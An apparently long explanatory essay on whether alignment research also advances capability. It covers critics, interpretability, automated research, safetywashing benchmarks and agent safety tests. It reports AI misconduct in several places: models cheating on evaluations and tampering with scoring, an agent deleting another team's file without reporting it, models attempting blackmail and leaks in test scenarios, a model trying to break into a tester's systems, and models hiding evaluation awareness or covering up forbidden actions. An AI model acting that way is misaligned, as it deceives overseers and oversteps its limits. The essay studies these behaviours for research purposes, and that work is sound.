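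These results count against the 2023 paper's claim that process supervision is "inherently safer". They also mean that process supervision is a less important source of capability than its first results suggested. Researchers still use it for both safety and capability. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses one framework to train process reward models for mathematics and for alignment goals that no program can check. The contribution of this work to commercial reasoning models is hard to trace because companies rarely publish their full training methods.

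### Models that find mistakes

In 2024, OpenAI reported on CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of other models' work to help human reviewers. *Defining alignment research* quotes the result that such critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

The reviewers had missed the errors, which matters for safety because a model that can get mistakes past a reviewer may also get sabotage past one. A good critic makes both harder. But the errors were in training data, and correcting training data produces a better model. Ngo expects oversight methods to become important for generating training data as people find it harder to label AI outputs correctly without help.

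In his later essay, he writes that grading tasks nobody can currently check may be the next big bottleneck in capabilities. He expects most oversight research to be good enough to produce training data for today's models but not to supervise much more capable ones.

Suppose people can reliably judge work up to difficulty level 5, and a critic raises this to level 8. If the developer uses the critic only to inspect a model that works at level 6, people can now check everything the model does, with two levels to spare. If the developer instead uses the critic's verdicts as rewards and trains the model up to level 8, that margin disappears. If the model then generalises to level 10, it will be doing work that nobody can judge, and the critic will have helped it get there. The same research is used in both cases, but the developer trains the model further in the second.

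Ngo's prediction could be wrong, because oversight might improve faster than the models it supervises, particularly if finding a flaw is easier than avoiding one. He bases his prediction on what he has seen companies do. He says Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI instead of finding principled ways for people to verify a model's behaviour. It replaced human feedback with AI feedback and had models write evaluations and attack one another. Speaking as an outsider, he suspects that Anthropic now relies on AI help too haphazardly to know whether its current models deceive it.

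### Reading a model's internals

When a language model processes text, it represents the text at each stage as long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these mean. The safety argument for this work is that activations may reveal things about a model that its answers don't. For example, a researcher who could read them might be able to tell that a model was holding back in a test of its abilities.

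*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that Anthropic trained as a pair. One turns a language model's activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The pair earns a reward when the rebuilt activations match the originals, so the description has to carry information about what the language model was computing. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the team used this tool to find cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. Nothing in the training rewards a description for being true, so the team confirmed the findings by other methods.

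The same knowledge could raise capability in several ways. One is steering, in which researchers change a model's activations while it runs. They might record the average activations when the model reasons carefully and when it reasons carelessly, and call the difference *v*. They then replace the activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength of the push. Ngo's 2024 essay gives steering as a way to extract more capable behaviour from a model. It is a form of elicitation, since it adds no knowledge. A safety tester needs to bring out hidden abilities to find out what a model could do, and a company may want to bring them out to sell them.

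Alignment research could also raise capability by extracting what a model has learned but cannot express. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, may contain facts about protein folding that no biologist has worked out. Ngo thinks that methods for getting honest reports of what a model has learned could help AI systems use such facts. He also expects that most research into how optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters in training) work will mainly help people design better ones.

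These are arguments about what could happen, and *Defining alignment research* names no model that became more capable in any of these ways. The slow progress of interpretability is a reason to doubt that the effect has been large. For years Anthropic's team tried to explain fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Researchers who can't fully explain a network will struggle to redesign it, although a partial explanation might be enough to improve one component.

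Lindsey's reasons for the change are good evidence that interpretability is useful for safety now. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes while it reasons, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also needs to know why its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Monitors built on its interpretability tools already run on its products, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

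A monitor that only reads activations doesn't change the model's abilities. It may still affect the pace of AI indirectly, because a company that can catch misbehaviour may release a model it would otherwise have held back. The research behind the monitor is harder to classify, because Lindsey's team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's alignment, and knowledge of how training shapes models is useful to anyone who trains them.

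A company interested in interpretability may want to make its models safer, more capable, or both, and its interest alone doesn't show which. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks between OpenAI and the interpretability company Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, during which Altman was particularly interested in one Goodfire researcher's work.

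### Handing the research to AI

According to Ngo's 2026 essay, Leike has advocated automating alignment research for many years, and Anthropic pushed hard towards it in the year before the essay. The argument for automation is that alignment will fall further behind if AI speeds up capabilities research while alignment researchers work unaided. AI systems could do far more research than the field could hire people to do, provided that people can check the results more easily than they could produce them.

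In 2024, Ngo had some sympathy with this. He thought the big breakthroughs in alignment would probably resemble new theories in physics, which are simple and easy to recognise, rather than a huge program that someone has to inspect line by line. That made him "optimistic about automating it in a way that humans can verify". By 2026 he objected to the companies' version of the idea because, he said, making a model better at alignment research is "obviously extremely similar" to making it better at capabilities research.

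Alignment research and capabilities research require overlapping skills. Højmark and colleagues' study of o3, for instance, involved preparing training data, fine-tuning copies of a model, designing tests and ruling out rival explanations. A model that could do all this unaided could also try out new training recipes and work out why one beat another. Ngo adds that if companies had been automating alignment research a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models in the process, especially if they had aimed to improve conceptual reasoning.

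Advocates reply, according to Ngo, that a model's skill at alignment research and its skill at capabilities research may diverge in some circumstances, and that work on the alignment side would then make a difference. The two may well diverge, but perhaps in favor of capabilities research. A capabilities researcher usually finds out quickly whether an idea worked, because a score goes up. An alignment researcher may want to know whether a method will still work on a system that doesn't exist yet, and no current test can settle that. Since training works best when results can be checked, models are likely to become good at capabilities research first.

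In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't show how much of the work was alignment research.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how help from AI affected Anthropic's progress. It examined internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when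 other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

Progress that is twice as fast implies that each researcher is getting much more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Research on algorithms in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that treats these as equally important,

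research output = √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, doubling output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and arrives at about ten times. She calls this figure very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

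Her model could support an argument for automating alignment research, though she does not make it. Work that needs little computing power gains more from extra labour. If labour and computing power have equal weight, ten times the labour multiplies output by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If labour has nine-tenths of the weight, as it might in theoretical alignment work, output rises by a factor of 10^0.9, or about 7.9. AI would then speed up theory more than the search for better algorithms. But this assumes that AI helps as much with theory as with well-defined tasks, and METR's evidence comes mostly from well-defined tasks.

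Differential progress depends on how much AI speeds up each kind of research. Suppose that without AI's help, adequate safety methods would take six years and dangerous systems eight, a margin of two years. If AI doubles the pace of both, the times become three years and four, and the margin shrinks to one year. If it doubles the pace of capabilities research but speeds up safety research by only a fifth, safety methods take five years and arrive a year after dangerous systems. To finish in time, safety research would have to go at least one and a half times as fast as before. Nobody has published separate figures for how much AI speeds up safety and capabilities research.

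A company could improve the ratio by reserving its best models for safety research, at least for a while, but training them to be good researchers helps both safety and capabilities research. Anthropic's safety policy treats the resulting faster progress as a danger sign. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what its current models had done. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),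 METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### Research kept private

Evidence about AI's effect on research can itself be dual-use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help competitors develop AI faster. Outsiders therefore have to judge the risk without much of the data. Anthropic's explanation is hard to take entirely at face value, because a company also has commercial reasons to keep such information from its rivals.

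MIRI had no product to protect, but it had kept research private for a similar reason. The research was on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, which is far removed from training a chatbot. Even so, *Defining alignment research* reports that MIRI kept the work secret because it thought the work could advance capabilities.

The fear made sense given what MIRI hoped to do with the theory. As Ngo understands it, MIRI doubted that anyone could align an AI built by ordinary deep learning, and used this to justify trying to build a general AI on its own theoretical foundations. A theory good enough for that would have greatly advanced capabilities. Developers instead reached today's systems by making neural networks larger and training them better, without a new theory of intelligence. This suggests agent foundations was a smaller capabilities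 risk than MIRI feared, although nobody outside MIRI can check this against the unpublished results.

Ngo now favours agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that companies will build anyway, so publishing the theory should carry less risk than it would have when MIRI hoped to build an AI from it. A commenter on his 2024 essay, who works on theories of agents, compares the subject to assembling a dangerous machine, where the dangerous parts are best fitted last. Theorists could begin with the parts that don't help anyone build an agent, but the commenter doubts there is still time to work in that order.

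## Do alignment benchmarks measure anything besides capability?

Some alignment benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, do measure something besides capability, but scores on the best-known ones mostly follow general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with general capability, so a developer could expect a better score just from making a more capable model. This was less likely for benchmarks of how a model behaves, such as whether it flatters its user.

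The team, mostly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wanted to find out which benchmarks allow safetywashing, in which a company presents a larger model's better score as progress on safety. A high correlation between a benchmark's scores and capability shows that the benchmark allows this, but not that any company has done it.

### From scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues began with a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as common sense, logic, medicine and mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores wouldn't count for more.

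They then reduced each model's 12 scores to one by principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise related measurements. It finds the weights *w*, one for each benchmark, that spread the models out as far as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1):

capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

Models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the others, so this sum serves as a measure of general capability. It ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models.

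Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, counting a higher score as safer. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. If no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 100%, opposite orders give −100%, and unrelated orders give about 0. Ren and colleagues call the result the benchmark's capabilities correlation. They also compared safety scores with the computing power that developers had used in training, where they could estimate it, and got similar figures for most benchmarks.

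To judge what counts as a high correlation, they measured how closely the capability benchmarks correlated with one another, which averaged 67.5%. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

The 67.5% makes a slightly generous standard for calling a benchmark a capability test, because it compares single benchmarks, whereas the capability score combines twelve and averages out their quirks. Suppose a thirteenth capability benchmark correlated at 67.5% with each of the twelve, and they did so with one another. Its correlation with their combined score would be

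0.675 × √12 / √(1 + 11 × 0.675) ≈ 81%

A safety benchmark with a correlation of around 81% to capability ranks models much as another capability benchmark would, while one at 67.5% follows capability less closely.

### What the 2024 results showed

The models in the study are long out of date, so the figures below describe how the benchmarks worked in 2024.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation, chat models |
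|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as judged by another model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer to a rival model's | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% |
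| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA ranked the models about as a thirteenth capability benchmark would have, and MT-Bench came close. Chatbot Arena's figure of 62.1% is lower, but about the same as that of MATH, the capability benchmark that fitted the combined score least well. The Arena figure also rests on fewer models, because some of the 26 were not in the Arena.

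Ren and colleagues used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as their main alignment benchmarks. Chatbot Arena scores models by which answers people prefer, and MT-Bench uses a language model to grade answers by criteria meant to match people's preferences. A model can therefore score higher just by knowing more, as it could in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT. Ren and colleagues conclude that many distinctions researchers draw between alignment and capability are "distinctions without a difference".

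That conclusion is right about these two benchmarks but doesn't follow for alignment itself. Neither benchmark separates a model that can't give a good answer from one that can but doesn't, the distinction intent alignment depends on. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this, writing that if the dangerous failures of alignment will persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them. Someone who worries about those failures could accept every figure in the table and conclude that the field needs different tests.

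The ethics results suggest what those tests might look like. ETHICS checks whether a model recognises moral considerations, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test record what it does. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may measure capability and tests of a model's tendencies may measure something else. But they warn against relying on this rule without checking, because plausible arguments about what a benchmark measures have often been wrong.

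A negative correlation with capability doesn't necessarily make a benchmark better either. WMDP tests models on dangerous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safer, so the least capable models tend to get the safest scores. Its scores correlate with capability even more strongly than ETHICS scores do, but negatively. Ren and colleagues say WMDP is not prone to safetywashing because nobody can improve the score by building a more capable model, but a developer could improve it by building a worse one.

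Ren and colleagues are less convincing on scalable oversight. They tested GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. Scores on the two had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with general capabilities, and the researchers concluded that oversight benchmarks are highly liable to safetywashing. But an oversight experiment might use these questions to compare how well a person answers alone and then with an AI's help. A model's own score on GPQA doesn't measure that difference. The criticism does apply to anyone who reports the model's own score as progress on oversight, and Ren and colleagues say that much of the research had drifted towards improving accuracy on mathematics and other questions.

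### The choice of metric

A benchmark's correlation with capability can also depend on how researchers score the answers. The clearest case is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time.

Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the actual outcomes. Root mean squared calibration error compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right at that level. Lower is better for both. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%.

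The reason is that the Brier score contains two things. If *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, then

Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

The first part is the squared calibration error. The second part gets smaller as a model approaches perfect accuracy, whatever its confidence. For example, one hypothetical model gets half its answers right and always says it is 50% sure, while another gets 90% right and always says it is 100% sure.

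| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Stated confidence | 50% | 100% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, yet the second has the better Brier score. A company that reported only Brier scores could present a gain in accuracy as a gain in calibration.

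TruthfulQA is another example. The 81.2% correlation comes from its multiple-choice version. When models wrote their own answers and another model judged whether these were both true and informative, the correlation was 72.9%. It fell to 32.8% when only truth counted, because "I have no comment" is a truthful answer that any model can give. Whether TruthfulQA is a capability benchmark under the 40% rule therefore depends on how researchers treat a refusal to answer.

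BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has two versions. In the first, the text leaves the answer unclear, so a model that names a culprit may be relying on a stereotype. In the second, the text gives the answer, and the model only needs to read it correctly. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the first version and 76.8% for the second. BBQ's makers meant the second version as a comparison for the first, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result. They take this as evidence that a benchmark's makers can't control how companies use it.

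### What a correlation across models leaves out

Ren and colleagues compared different models. A safety researcher usually wants to know how a method changes a single model, which a correlation across models doesn't show.

Suppose the more capable of five hypothetical models, P to T, score higher on an honesty test. In a second case, a new training method adds 15 points to each model's honesty score without improving its capability. In a third case, only P's developer uses the method, in a stronger form that adds 45 points.

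| Model | Capability | Honesty before | Honesty if all use the method | Honesty if only P uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 40 | 55 | 85 |
| Q | 30 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| R | 40 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| S | 50 | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| T | 60 | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Capabilities correlation | | 100% | 100% | 0% |

When every developer uses the method, all five models become more honest and none becomes more capable, but the correlation stays at 100% because their order hasn't changed. When only P's developer uses it, P moves from last to first in honesty and the others each drop one place. The squared rank differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0. The test is the same in both cases, but its correlation with capability depends on which models researchers include and how developers trained them.

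Some methods have improved alignment scores without a general gain in capability. RLHF raised most of the InstructGPT models' TruthfulQA scores while lowering some of their capability scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and found that prompts could reduce cheating without any change to the models. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

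Ren and colleagues acknowledge this limit and accept that the Brier score may be a good way to compare calibration methods on a single model. But they think asking researchers to hold the model constant has rarely worked. For example, early research on whether image classifiers could handle blurred or noisy pictures used measures that adjusted for general accuracy, but later researchers stopped using them. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise the score in whatever way is easiest. This is a good reason not to advertise a new product with a benchmark that correlates highly with capability, but it gives us little reason to dismiss an experiment that did hold the model constant.

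A property can also matter for safety even if it always improves with capability. Suppose a medical assistant gives a dangerous dose in 20% of difficult cases, the next generation in 10%, and the one after that in 5%, only because the models know more medicine. A test of safe dosing would have a capabilities correlation of 100%, but patients would still be better off with the last model.

Ren and colleagues argue that if bigger models will solve a problem anyway, safety researchers should put their extra effort into problems that will remain or get worse. This makes sense if the solution will arrive before anyone relies on the system. But if hospitals adopt the assistant when its rate of dangerous doses is 10%, a method that cuts the rate to 5% one generation early halves the number of dangerous doses in the meantime. A rank correlation can't show whether the solution will arrive in time,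 because it doesn't measure how fast the score improves or what score would be good enough.

Ren and colleagues do not claim that AI gets safer as it gets more capable. The same gains that make models more accurate also give them more of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests for. A company could truthfully report better scores on most of its safety benchmarks while its models became more dangerous overall.

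### Tests for agents

Later benchmarks test agents, which use tools and take actions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They asked whether a developer choosing a model could use one benchmark's score in place of another's.

R-Judge gives a model records of what an agent did and asks it to decide whether the behaviour was unsafe. AgentHarm gives the model harmful multi-step tasks and measures how much of each task it completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether the model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads. Only five models have results on AgentDojo, but 18 completed the other three benchmarks, which ranked them very differently. In the scores below, 1 is safest.

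| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: hidden instructions resisted | AgentHarm: harmful tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. A developer who wanted "the safest model" would therefore choose a different one depending on the benchmark. This doesn't mean that any of the benchmarks is faulty, since they test different behaviour. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it is incompetent, as some of the phone agents in Tang and colleagues' study did.

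R-Judge's official score has a worse problem. It uses F1, which combines precision (how many of the records a model calls unsafe really are unsafe) with recall (how many of the unsafe records it finds). A program that called every record unsafe would find all of them, so its recall would be 1. Its precision would be 0.527, because 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 ≈ 0.690

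Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.702. The program scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on harmless and unsafe records.

The choice of metric also affected how closely R-Judge scores followed capability. Wang and colleagues reported correlations with MMLU scores of 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for recognising harmless records.

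### How many models are enough?

When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

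The 2024 study had 26 chat models, which is better but still not many. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±39% about one time in twenty, so the 40% rule is roughly the point where a correlation can be distinguished from zero. But the models were not all unrelated, since eight were versions of Qwen-1.5 in different sizes. Correlations near 80% are too strong to be explained by the small sample and the related models, but the true correlation for jailbreaks, measured at −31.4%, could easily be zero.

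*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Wang and colleagues' most worrying result has the same problem. They put models in fictional scenarios where the models could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Across 21 models, the correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −0.44, so models with higher capability scores tended to behave worse. The study measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge and not the ability to plan or use tools.

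Wang and colleagues then added 19 models, and the correlation across all 40 was −0.16. They estimated the change in correlation at 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.78. Because the interval includes zero, they can't conclude that the relationship weakened. It would also be rash to conclude from the first 21 models that more capable models are generally more inclined to blackmail.

Who made a model seemed to matter more. Wang and colleagues compared seven developers that had at least three models each. After they adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking results, and for more than half in a test of resistance to jailbreaks. They don't claim that developers' training caused these differences, because each developer contributed only a few models and an exam score may miss other kinds of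 ability.

The team's best evidence that a safety benchmark can measure something besides knowledge comes from comparing AgentHarm with the jailbreak test, which both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The team predicted each model's rank on both tests from its capability rank, then compared the gaps between actual and predicted ranks. Across 19 models, the gaps on the two tests had a correlation of 0.72. A model that was safer on AgentHarm than its exam scores predicted was usually safer than predicted on the jailbreak test too. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and OpenAI models graded both tests, so shared quirks in the grading may have contributed. Even so, if both benchmarks measured only knowledge, these gaps would have shown little correlation.

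### Cheating by recent models

Newer models differ a great deal in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

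The table combines results from the tracker with others reported in Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
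| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon came out within days of each other and are both among the strongest models available, but Neon cheated ten times as often. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which again suggests that the developer matters. Capability may still explain part of the spread, since some of the strongest models cheated least and an older Gemini model had one of the worst results. A model may also cheat less because it recognises it is being tested.

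The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared cheating with capability in tests where a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden code. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that cheating rates showed no clear trend as capability rose. AISI attributes the differences in rates between models largely to how developers trained them, including their alignment training. AISI counted attempts with an automatic monitor, which may miss some. The counts may also include honest mistakes, because some models described their actions as allowed when AISI asked about them.

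Cheating can also distort the comparison by raising capability scores. In Kouremetis's tests without any warning, models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. One model's score was about five times too high. Suppose two models can each solve 30% of a set of tasks honestly, but one passes another 30% by cheating. It scores 60% and looks twice as capable as the honest model. A researcher comparing capability with honesty would then find that the "more capable" model was less honest, although both have the same ability.

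Even if the rate of cheating is unrelated to capability, AISI points out that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage. A weak model might look up an answer online, while a strong model that cheats just as often might attack the computers that run the test. In one case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

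## How do companies, funders and surveys decide what counts as safety work?

Everyone who counts safety work sets their own rule for what to include, and the totals differ widely. One bibliography aimed to cover about 360 pieces of research from five years, while a classifier built on a broader definition found about 45,000 articles from six years. Some rules are based on why researchers did the work, and others on its subject or where it appeared. None is based on whether the work reduced risk, because nobody can tell that from a paper.

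### Going by motive

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) covers research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to transform society. One of its purposes was to help donors compare organisations. It includes a paper only if concern about transformative AI directly motivated the work and the paper contains substantial material on making the outcome good. It excludes papers that the researchers would probably have written without that concern.

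Riedel and Deibel admit that judging motive is "inherently subjective". They do it because far too many papers are relevant to safety to include them all. For example, many researchers study how small changes to an image can fool a classifier, and most of them have never thought about transformative AI. The bibliography also includes papers that don't mention transformative AI, since some researchers leave it out because of how it might look.

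The two parts of the rule can conflict. Christiano worked on RLHF because he was worried about advanced AI, so his motive qualifies. But he defended the work partly by arguing that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway, and a strict reader could use that argument to exclude his work.

Even with the motive settled, the bibliography could show the field shrinking or growing, depending on which organisations and formats it included. These are its counts of technical safety research:

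| What counts | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from 17 organisations that work on safety | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from any organisation | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Blog posts and other web pages as well | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall in formal papers and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. They had probably not yet found some of the 2020 papers, and their coverage of blog posts was haphazard.

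Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also defines AI safety by intention, as technical work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects". It leaves out policy, security, general tests of capability and most work on misuse.

One of Arb's categories is "iterative alignment", which means nudging base models by optimising their output. Arb says that post-training teams at most AI companies do this, and that these teams have more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense". Many of those staff are presumably trying to build a better product, so they probably don't all meet Arb's own definition. Arb classes the work as engineering aimed at average behaviour, a combination that *Defining alignment research* treats as typical of capabilities research.

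Arb's reviews included about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. But Arb thinks the field is growing by only about 20% a year, which would have raised the count from 300 to 360 in 2025. By that estimate, most of the 2025 increase came from Arb searching harder, which it acknowledges doing.

### Going by where the work appeared

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected over 6,000 texts, including books, blog posts, interview transcripts and newsletter summaries. It focuses on 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from a preprint server, where researchers post work before formal review.

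They described alignment research as the study of how to ensure that AI benefits humans, which is close to outcome alignment. In practice, they included every Alignment Forum post except event notices. For papers, they started with Riedel and Deibel's bibliography, added others from two more bibliographies, a newsletter and their own searches, and removed anything "not about AI alignment research". The collection therefore reflects what people in the field already regarded as alignment.

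This rule let in a lot of ordinary reinforcement learning. Among the texts that Kirchner and colleagues labelled "agent alignment", the most prolific author was Sergey Levine, best known for teaching robots skills. He had 55 articles, while Stuart Russell had 23.

The team then trained a classifier to find papers they had missed. It learned to separate the 707 papers from 1,679 others that those papers cited, using only titles and abstracts. Its AUC was 0.75, which means that given one alignment paper and one of the others, it would rate the alignment paper higher three times in four. Guessing would do so half the time.

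That was a hard test, because alignment researchers often cite papers on similar subjects. The classifier easily rejected papers on quantum physics. But Kirchner and colleagues then ran it over the server's whole AI section, where many papers resemble alignment research, and it added 4,621 papers to the original 707. Most of the enlarged collection therefore consists of papers that a program classified as alignment research.

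The program also had no direct access to motives. Riedel and Deibel could include a paper because they knew why it was written, even if the reason wasn't in the abstract. A classifier trained partly on their choices can learn only the vocabulary and subjects that tend to go with those motives, and a capabilities researcher can use the same vocabulary.

### Going by subject

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI safety research as work that helps AI systems do their intended jobs in real use with "minimal adverse side effects". This covers alignment with human values and intentions, but also bias, explainability, testing and user training. The definition doesn't consider researchers' motives, and it applies to credit-scoring programs as well as to superintelligence.

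ETO also lists what it leaves out:

- general improvements in accuracy or efficiency
- arguments about what fairness or ethics requires
- most work on privacy
- AI used to solve safety problems in other fields, such as crime prevention
- research agendas
- studies of AI research itself

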